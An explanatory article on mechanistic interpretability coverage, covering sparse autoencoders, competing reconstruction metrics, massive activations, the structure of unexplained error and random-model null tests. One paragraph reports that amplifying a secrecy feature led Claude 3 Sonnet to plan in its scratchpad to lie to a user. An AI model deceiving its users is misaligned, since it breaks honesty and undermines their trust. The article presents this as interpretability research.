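# Interpretability coverage: how much of a frontier model's computation its known features explain

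## What interpretability coverage is a fraction of

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by having the network repeatedly predict the next piece of text and adjusting them slightly each time. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, and people learn almost nothing from looking at the weights. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, tries to break the model's internal activity into parts that people can name and work out how those parts produce its behaviour.

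Coverage is the share of a model's computation that its known features account for. People quote figures from under 1% to 25%, often for frontier models (the most capable ones of the day), but the field has not agreed on what these are percentages of. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took apart a tiny one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* and described its coverage as "the question we're least able to answer". The question has not become easier for later models, which are far larger.

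### Activations, neurons and features

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back, so the vector is always the sum of its original value and the updates so far. This sum is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

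Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. They are computed anew for every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. An MLP block computes with units called neurons, each of which outputs one number per token.

Most neurons in real models respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal case, an image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one thing, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve.

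The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents one concept. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. If most concepts are absent from most text, the network can give each concept one of these almost-perpendicular directions, and the overlap will rarely cause problems. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, features that share dimensions do interfere with one another, and the network has to filter out the noise.

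Bricken and colleagues, for example, found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the one-layer model's training text. The feature's direction has noticeable coefficients on 27 of the model's 512 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity tracks the feature best responds to a mix of non-English languages, so anyone examining the neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

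Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons, because training can favour them even without it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four concepts to represent. The concepts are equally common, never occur together, and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that concept's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for the lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Partly for this reason, they stopped trying to build models whose neurons each represent one concept and instead worked on separating the concepts mixed together in ordinary models' activations.

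### How a sparse autoencoder works

Unmixing means working out which features, from a much larger set, produced a given few hundred or few thousand numbers. Because there are more features than numbers, the problem normally has no single answer, but it becomes solvable if only a few features are active at a time.

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's activations while keeping that model's weights fixed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The set of features an SAE learns is called its dictionary.

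The first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector *x* and computes a strength for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here the encoder weights pick out a pattern in *x*, the bias *b* sets a threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The output is a sparse code, a list of millions of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

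The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from that code. Each feature has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

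$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}\|_2 \right]$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is a penalty for every active feature, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction, because the autoencoder could otherwise keep the penalty small by using tiny strengths and very long directions. The constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

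The formula has no term for meaning or for what the model later does with *x*. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability, and that they do not know how to tell whether its two terms are properly balanced. This matters for coverage because a researcher can improve the reconstruction by lowering λ or enlarging the dictionary without making the model any easier to understand. The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate the strength of active features, an effect known as shrinkage, so even a complete dictionary would leave some of the activity unexplained.

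Bricken and colleagues deliberately avoided a more powerful unmixing algorithm. They worried that it could recover features that the model itself cannot read from the activations, which would inflate the count of features the model uses. An autoencoder has about the same computing power as an MLP layer, so it gives a fairer estimate.

The features come out of training without names. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists two ways to find out what a feature represents. Researchers can collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, or they can intervene in the model along the feature's decoder direction and see what changes.

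### Candidate denominators

Calculating a percentage from a dictionary of features requires deciding what to count and what to divide by. Bricken and colleagues suggested three versions of the question: how much of the layer's contribution to the loss the features explain, how much of the model's behaviour people can understand, and, if a definite set of "true features" exists, what fraction of them the dictionary contains. Other methods use other denominators, and the main candidates are listed below.

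| Divide by | Count | What the fraction leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations | The part that the features rebuild | Whether the model uses that part, and whether anyone can read the features |
| Prediction quality | The part that survives when rebuilt activations replace the real ones | Rare abilities that hardly move the average |
| Concepts the model knows | Concepts that have a feature | How the model uses a concept; the total is also unknown |
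| Steps behind one answer | Steps that run through features with names | Every other prompt |
| Neurons or weights | Those with a description that passes a test | Concepts that exist only as patterns across many units |

For variation in activations, the usual figure is variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. In Claude 3 Sonnet it came to at least 65%. That is a statement about one layer. Templeton and colleagues suspect that models smear many features across several layers. The residual stream gathers up whatever the earlier layers have contributed to such a feature, but a dictionary for the middle of the model cannot properly capture one that later layers have yet to finish.

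Measuring coverage by prediction quality also requires a baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss is 3.0, and that it rises to 3.4 when activations rebuilt from the features replace the real ones and to 5.0 when researchers set the layer to zero. The features then recover 1.6 points of the 2.0-point increase, or 80%. With a less damaging baseline, such as replacing the real activation with the layer's average, the loss might rise only to 4.0, and the same features would score 60%. Both percentages are valid, but readers can learn very little from a loss-recovered figure without knowing its baseline.

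Explained variance also does not always match prediction quality, since a small error may harm predictions more than a large one if it falls on something the model depends on. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore score their dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on both measures, and find that the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy differs across layers and model components. A single percentage for a whole model would average over these differences.

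Concepts are the most natural thing to count and the hardest, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model represents. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains and were not sure that "all the features" is the right way to think about it. One reason for doubt is feature splitting. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had a single feature for base64, a scheme for encoding data as text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, one of which responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary readable text, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Another dictionary for the same model had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Whether these count as one concept or over a hundred depends on how finely one divides concepts.

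Coverage also depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that an autoencoder cannot reliably recover a concept that is absent or extremely rare in its training activations. The survey uses "coverage" to mean the range of concepts in the training data. A narrow range is one cause of low coverage in the sense used here.

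Researchers can count the denominator when they measure coverage over traced answers or audited neurons, because a prompt has a finite number of tokens and a model has a known number of neurons. The difficulty is knowing what the resulting score implies about the rest of the model.

### What "explained" can mean

The numerator is just as ambiguous. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. A researcher who has done some of this may call part of a model "explained" and mean that features reconstruct it, that the features are labeled correctly, or that people understand the mechanism.

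Rebuilding the activations is the weakest claim and the easiest to measure. Sharkey and colleagues note that a big enough dictionary could rebuild them perfectly by assigning one entry to every data point, but it would be no easier to read than the activations themselves.

For a label to be correct, the feature should fire when, and only when, the concept is present. Features often manage this only in part. Of all the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active, 81% are in Arabic script. The share is 98% when the feature is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active, so "Arabic script" describes the strong activations much better than the weak ones. The feature also misses some Arabic text, such as certain instances of the prefix "al-", where a different feature fires instead. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson reported a similar pattern for Claude 3 Sonnet in Anthropic's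 *Circuits Updates* (2024). They had a version of Claude rate how relevant a concept was to samples of text, then checked how often the matching feature fired. The loose labels did not fit perfectly, and several features seemed to represent a broad topic together.

Understanding a mechanism means knowing how the weights compute a feature and what later layers do with it. Sharkey and colleagues require this knowledge to be good enough to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Sparse autoencoders alone do not provide it, because they find directions in the activations, which the mechanisms act on. Working out the mechanisms, which lie in the weights and the nonlinear steps between layers, takes further analysis.

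Interventions close some of this gap. When Templeton and colleagues forced a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum strength, Claude 3 Sonnet planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. The feature can evidently influence behaviour, but the experiment does not establish when the model uses it without intervention, or for what. The researchers also warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, and a well-labelled feature for deception is compatible with any of them.

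The share of variation that features reconstruct is therefore a poor guide to coverage in the stricter senses. If features reconstruct 65% of the variation in a layer, but only half of that comes from features with correct labels, the labelled share is about a third. The share that anyone understands as a mechanism could be far smaller. The one-half is hypothetical, but some discount of this kind applies to every variance figure.

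### Where the circulating percentages come from

People repeatedly cite four figures for how much of a frontier model is understood (under 1%, under 5%, under 10%, and 15 to 25%), but none of them is a measurement of coverage.

The wiki page *Mechanistic Interpretability* puts the understood share of frontier models' computations at less than 5%, but it doesn't explain how to count computations. The same sentence appears on more than one copy of the wiki, so the copies are not independent evidence. The closest thing to a published basis is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and believed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Dividing the first number by the second gives at most about 3%. Amodei did not do this division, and any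 link between his essay and the wiki's figure is a guess.

The 3% figure would be unreliable in any case. Its denominator is a belief rather than a measurement, and its numerator is generous, since about 65% of the features in the 34-million-feature dictionary were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of those may stand for very rare concepts, but dropping them all leaves about 12 million features and lowers the fraction to roughly 1.2%. Claude 3 Sonnet was also a medium-sized model from early 2024, so applying the result to a frontier model adds more uncertainty.

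The "under 1%" figure most likely comes from a short note by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, in the *Circuits Updates*. Olah considered a dictionary of 13 million features, close to the number of live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also discuss small coffee shops in the city and answer questions about street intersections. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. That suggests Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, which would therefore contain 1% or less of them.

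This is a reasonable rough argument, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. It applies a ratio from one city to everything the model knows. It also assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature, when a model might store a shop as a combination of more general features. I give its conclusion more weight because Templeton and colleagues, who studied the same model, also thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short.

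A dictionary of features can cover 1% of a model's concepts and still reconstruct most of its activity. Olah expected the vast majority of features to be missing, but he expected the missing ones to matter less because they rarely occur. Similarly, the most common 1% of English words make up most of any page.

The figure "under 10%" resembles the result of an experiment on GPT-4. Sharkey and colleagues recount that Gao and colleagues inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into the model, so that it had to run on rebuilt activations. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power. That 10% measures the training compute of an equally good model, not the share of GPT-4 that the features explain. Prediction loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a very large cut in compute. There is no evidence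 that the people who quote "under 10%" have this experiment in mind.

No known measurement supports the range of 15 to 25%, and no known published count of features or concepts would produce it by division.

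## Rebuilding a model's activity from its features

Reconstruction scores, unlike the four figures above, come from experiments. A researcher runs text through a model, rebuilds the activations at one point in the network from a dictionary of features, and checks the copy's accuracy. One way is to compare the copy with the original activations. Another is to feed the copy to the remaining layers and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Researchers have two ways to express that decline as a percentage, so there are three measures in all, and they can give vastly different scores for the same dictionary.

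### One dictionary, three scores

The first measure is variance explained. Many papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is one minus that score. A dictionary with an FVU of 1 does no better than guessing the average vector every time. For example, if a layer's activations have a variance of 100 and the rebuilt vectors have a mean squared error of 35, the FVU is 0.35 and the dictionary explains 65% of the variance.

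The second measure is loss recovered. A model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Running the model on the copy raises the loss, and so does ablating the layer, which means wiping out its activations altogether. Loss recovered is the share of the ablation damage that the dictionary avoids:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

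Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 on the rebuilt activations and 12 when the researcher sets the layer to zero. The dictionary recovers 9.8 of the 10 points of loss that zeroing the layer adds, or 98%. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), such comparisons are a common test of sparse autoencoders.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed the third measure, which one can call compute-equivalent loss. Models of the same design get better along a fairly smooth curve as their developers spend more computing power on training. Any given loss therefore corresponds to some amount of training compute, and the score is that amount as a share of what the original model received:

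$$\frac{C^*}{C_{\text{original}}}, \qquad \text{where } L(C^*) = L_{\text{rebuilt}}$$

In the example, if every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2 in this range, a model trained on a tenth of the compute would reach a loss of 2.2. The dictionary therefore scores 10%.

So the same dictionary can correctly be scored at 65%, 98% or 10%. The first number measures how well it reconstructs the activations. The other two compare the same 0.2 rise in loss with different quantities.

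### Why the baseline decides the headline

Loss recovered equals one minus the ratio of the increase in loss from using the dictionary's reconstruction to the increase in loss from ablation. The increase from ablation can be very large, and it depends on the model, the layer and the kind of ablation, but not on the dictionary.

Setting the residual stream to zero deletes everything the model has computed so far, including which words it has read. The invented loss of 12 is worse than the roughly 11.5 a model would get by guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens. Against that baseline, a dictionary that raised the loss from 2.0 to 3.0 would still score 90%, even though it would cut the typical probability of the right token by nearly two thirds. Gao and colleagues object to the zero baseline because even a dictionary that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can get a high score.

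The forum post *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* suggests dividing the increase in loss by the increase from the gentler mean ablation, which replaces each activation with the layer's average. It also suggests plotting the resulting "performance hit" against sparsity, because using more features at once can nearly always make a dictionary more accurate. The post treats setting all the features to zero as roughly equivalent to mean ablation. Zeroing the features differs from zeroing the activations because it leaves the decoder's constant term in place, so a paper that mentions only "zero ablation" may not make clear which one it used.

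The choice of site causes a similar problem. Zeroing the output of one MLP block removes a single update from the residual stream, while zeroing the residual stream removes all of them. The score for an MLP dictionary therefore has a much smaller denominator, so the dictionary could harm the model less than a residual-stream dictionary does and still score lower.

Compute-equivalent loss avoids ablation but depends on the slope of the training curve. The dictionary in the example would score 32% if a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.4 instead of 0.2, and 1% if it lowered the loss by 0.1. The measure also requires a series of models trained with different amounts of compute. OpenAI had such a series for GPT-4, but most outside researchers don't have one for the models they study. Two models with the same average loss can also have different abilities. GPT-4 running on rebuilt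 activations may have lost rare knowledge but kept skills that a smaller model with the same loss lacks.

I think the compute comparison is the more informative of the two for a strong model, because developers spend enormous sums to lower the loss by a few tenths. Neither percentage measures how much of the model anyone understands.

### The 2024 results on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The two best-known results date from 2024, and they used different measures. Templeton and colleagues reported variance explained for their three dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer:

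| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features, roughly | Active per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | under 300 | at least 65% |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | under 300 | at least 65% |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | under 300 | at least 65% |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. The published 65% is a minimum for all three dictionaries, so it can't be used to work out how much the extra features improved accuracy. Training loss fell as the dictionaries grew, roughly as a power law in the compute used to train them. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the features capture the model's computations.

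Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 on activations from 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected to find many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Their autoencoder uses TopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no penalty on feature strengths, so it avoids the shrinkage that affects the older design. They also changed the encoder's starting weights and the training loss, which kept the share of dead features to 7%.

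This is the dictionary that left GPT-4 no better than a model trained with 10% of its compute. A footnote gives its score against the zero baseline as 98.2%. The choice of measure therefore changed the result for this real dictionary much as it did in the invented example.

Both GPT-4 figures come from experiments on passages of just 64 tokens, which the researchers thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also found that many features, especially in GPT-4, did not yet stand for a single concept, and the 98.2% includes the contribution of those features.

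A larger dictionary would have explained more, but perhaps only up to a point. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries includes an error term that does not shrink as features are added. With 128 features active per token, it implies that about 18% of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. This is a long extrapolation, and it may not hold for other training methods. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that sparse features cannot capture.

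### How a few huge activations distort the score

Like the other two measures, variance explained depends on a baseline, although it involves neither ablation nor a training curve. Its baseline is the total variance of the activations, and in many models one direction accounts for most of that variance.

The cause is a quirk of transformers known as massive activations. On a few tokens, often the first in a passage, a few dimensions of the residual stream take enormous values. Attention heads concentrate on these tokens, and the values can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten open models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component. They split the unexplained variance into two parts:

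$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Here *w* is the dominant direction's share of the variance. Sparse autoencoders rebuild that direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the error on everything else is multiplied by 1 − *w*, which is small.

The invented layer described earlier has a variance of 100 and an error of 35, so the variance explained is 65%. If the layer had one more direction with a variance of 9,900, and the dictionary copied it exactly, the total variance would be 10,000 and the error would still be 35. Variance explained would rise to 99.65%, even though the dictionary would be no better at rebuilding the rest of the activity.

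Real models can be more extreme than this. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries that explain 99.96% of the variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Dropping the first token of each passage solves the problem in some models but not others. It cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

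The length of the test passages can also change the score. For one published dictionary of the small model Pythia-160M, variance explained falls from 98% on passages of 128 tokens to 88% on passages of 2,049. First tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages, so the easy direction contributes less to the score. Outside that direction, variance explained changes only from 81% to 82%.

Variance explained can also rank two dictionaries in the wrong order. Delisle and Tan trained one dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B on "whitened" activations, which they had rescaled to make the variance more even across directions. Its total error was 2.4 times that of the standard dictionary, yet the model predicted better when running on its reconstructions, with a loss of 2.46 instead of 2.50. The whitened dictionary copied everything except the dominant direction more accurately than the standard one did.

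Gao and colleagues had found a much more regular relationship. When they varied only the size of the dictionary and held the number of active features fixed, reconstruction error and the rise in loss were related by a clean power law. The two findings are compatible. Variance explained seems to be a decent guide when comparing dictionaries made in the same way, but a poor one when the data was prepared differently.

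Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back, unchanged, to the rebuilt vector. This reduced the error outside that direction by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so most of that error remained.

### Scores for recent open dictionaries

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, is a large collection of free dictionaries for the company's Gemma 3 models. In the technical paper of the same name, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe dictionaries for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They report FVU and the rise in loss without an ablation baseline, and plot both against the number of active features. They also warn that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

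The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does the same for seven of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. It has dictionaries for every layer of these models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features each, of which 50 or 100 are active on any token. Nearly all the dictionaries have a negligible number of dead features, so the waste that affected the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is no longer a serious obstacle at this scale.

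Delisle and Tan scored samples from both collections on the same text, along with two older collections from 2024, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The table below gives the percentage of variance explained, with the percentage excluding the dominant direction in parentheses.

| Collection | Model | Features | Active per token | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 64k | about 60 | 95 (89) | 89 (75) | 83 (77) |
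| Qwen-Scope, largest activations removed | Qwen3-8B | 64k | 100 | 79 (79) | 72 (72) | 76 (74) |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 128k | 90 to 110 | 85 (85) | 85 (77) | 81 (80) |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 128k | about 35 | 67 (66) | 68 (68) | 64 (62) |

The Gemma Scope 2 row uses settings that Google recommends for most purposes in *gemma scope 2 4b it*, its download page for one set of the dictionaries. The rows can't be used to rank the four collections, because the models, dictionary sizes and numbers of active features all differ. The test text was short passages from Wikipedia articles, and developers may get different results on their own data. Still, these dictionaries leave between a tenth and two fifths of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, which is enough that the contents of the remainder matter.

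The Qwen-Scope scores depend heavily on whether the largest activations are included. The Qwen team filtered out extremely large activations before training but did not publish the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried several. The scores in the table are for the cutoff that removes the largest 0.8% of activations. With those activations left in, the early-layer dictionary goes from a respectable score to an FVU of 1.10, which is worse than guessing the average every time, while the late-layer dictionary's score rises from 76% to 94%.

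Filtering may also increase the model's loss. When Delisle and Tan trained a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B on filtered activations and then ran the model on it without a filter, the loss was 2.87, compared with 2.50 for the standard dictionary. The model depends on its massive activations, and a dictionary trained without them cannot reproduce them.

Scores for loss recovered are far higher and much closer together. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists dictionaries of about 64,000 features for Qwen3-8B that recover between 97% and 99% of the loss. One trained on a small random sample of data recovers 98.4%, and another with a hundred times the training budget and about the same number of active features recovers 98.9%. Near the top of the scale, the unrecovered share is the more useful number. Here it falls from 1.6% to 1.1%, which means that the second dictionary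 does about a third less damage to the model's predictions.

### From one layer to the whole model

Every score so far is for a single layer, and scores vary across a model's layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, He and colleagues found that dictionaries for the first two layers preserve most of the model's performance. Results get markedly worse over the next few layers, then gradually improve through the rest of the network. Variance explained stayed fairly high in almost every layer, so it did little to reveal the drop in performance.

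They also found that dictionaries for attention outputs preserved performance less well than those for the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma 3, where replacing the residual stream hurt performance most. The models and training recipes differ, and neither group explains the disagreement. A good score at one site therefore may not carry over to another, even within the same layer.

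A second difficulty is that a one-layer test doesn't measure how well anyone understands the other layers. Suppose a model has 40 layers and a researcher rebuilds the residual stream after layer 20. The first 20 layers and the last 20 still run as usual. A score of 98% shows that a few hundred features can represent the model's activity at that point with little loss. It doesn't show how the earlier layers produced those features or how the later layers use them.

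Replacing more layers makes the test stricter, but errors build up. The first substitution slightly changes every token's vector. These changes affect what the next layer's attention heads attend to, and some neurons don't fire when they should. The second dictionary then receives activations unlike any in its training data and adds its own error. By the end of the network, the vectors may be quite different from the ones the original model would have computed.

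In the invented example, if each of 40 substitutions raised the loss by 0.2 and the effects added up, the loss would rise from 2.0 to 10. Against the same baseline of 12, loss recovered would fall from 98% with one substitution to 20% with all 40. Real errors may not add up this way, because they could reinforce one another or later layers could correct some of them. Measuring their combined effect requires replacing the layers together.

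A good final prediction can also hide a change in how the model computed it. When a dictionary is trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, the model may reach the right output through importantly different computations in its later layers. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the new and original activations in those layers.

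Even with a perfect copy at every layer, the original attention heads and MLP blocks would still do the computing. Transcoders learn to imitate an MLP block, so that features replace part of the computation. McDougall and colleagues released transcoders for every layer of their five models. They also trained cross-layer transcoders, which cover all the MLP blocks in a model at once, but only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers.

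## Testing the explained and unexplained parts

If a dictionary explains 80% of the variance in a layer, the 80% may not be understood, and the other 20% may not consist of features that a larger dictionary would find. Researchers have tested the unexplained part by looking for patterns in the reconstruction errors. They have tested the explained part by comparing real dictionaries with deliberately meaningless ones, and by training the same dictionary repeatedly to see whether it learned the same features each time.

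### What the error consists of

Interpretability researchers call the unexplained part dark matter. For each token, it is an error vector, the real activation vector *x* minus the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examines these errors in published dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers collected about 247,000 activation vectors, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier to rebuild. They fitted linear formulas to 150,000 of the vectors and tested them on the rest.

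The first formula predicted the size of the error from *x*. It accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in squared error length, depending on the dictionary, and did worst in the first and last few layers. The abstract gives a figure of over 90%, which holds for only some dictionaries.

The second formula predicted the whole error vector by multiplying *x* by a matrix *B*. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. Shrinkage alone does not explain this result. The rebuilt vectors were about 10% too short, but if that were the only reason, the predicted error would have pointed almost exactly along *x*, with a cosine similarity close to 1 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). The actual similarity was about 0.5.

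The matrix therefore splits the error in two:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{r}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Suppose a dictionary leaves 35% of a layer's variance unexplained, and the matrix predicts 40% of that. The linear error is then 14% of the layer's variance and the nonlinear error is 21%. If a larger dictionary left 28% unexplained and the matrix predicted 25% of that, the linear error would fall to 7%, but the nonlinear error would stay at 21%.

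The numbers are invented, but the real dictionaries followed this pattern in the middle layers. With the same number of active features, wider dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell a little.

The researchers propose three sources of error. The dictionary lacks some features. Some of the activity may be dense, meaning no small set of features can represent it. The autoencoder also makes mistakes with the features it does have, such as giving them the wrong strength. The researchers expect missing features and dense activity to appear mostly as linear error, and the autoencoder's mistakes mostly as nonlinear error.

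To check this, they used a dictionary's rebuilt vectors as artificial activations. They added noise to the input to imitate dense activity, and noise to the output to imitate the autoencoder's mistakes. Their estimates of the input and output noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The same method failed on sums of random vectors, so it seems to need data that resembles real activations.

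Evidence from real activations supports the same conclusion but is weaker. The researchers trained new autoencoders on the two kinds of error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The autoencoder trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of their labels. The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added each kind of error back to the rebuilt activations, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that error.

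### Why larger dictionaries fail on the same tokens

The researchers could predict the size of a large dictionary's error on each token fairly well by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error by a constant. The prediction got worse as the difference in size between the dictionaries grew, but it stayed accurate overall. This suggests that a larger dictionary reduces the error on most tokens by a similar proportion, rather than fixing some tokens completely and leaving others unchanged.

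Their explanation is that the smaller dictionary, with 16,000 features, already has the most common ones. Much of its remaining error on a token is dense activity or the autoencoder's mistakes, and extra features remove little of either. The nonlinear error on individual tokens did stay mostly constant as the dictionaries grew, while the linear error shrank. The average score can therefore rise while the same passages remain poorly explained.

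The researchers tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. The first replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that picks features from the existing dictionary one at a time to fit each activation vector. It used the same number of features as the encoder but chose them better. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

The second method used dictionaries for earlier parts of the model. Their reconstructions of updates to the residual stream may contain information that the later dictionary has lost. Individual earlier components predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. This worked better than the new encoder, but most of the error remained, which fits the error floor that Gao and colleagues' formula implied for GPT-4.

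### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

The explained part calls for a null test, in which researchers apply a method to something that contains nothing of interest and check that its score drops. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They used the Pythia models, a family built for research, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

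- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (these are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter and leave the model);
- a control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

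The autoencoders used TopK with 32 active features and were trained on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each dictionary, based on the passages that activated each feature most. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the feature. These judgments produced an automated interpretability score for each feature.

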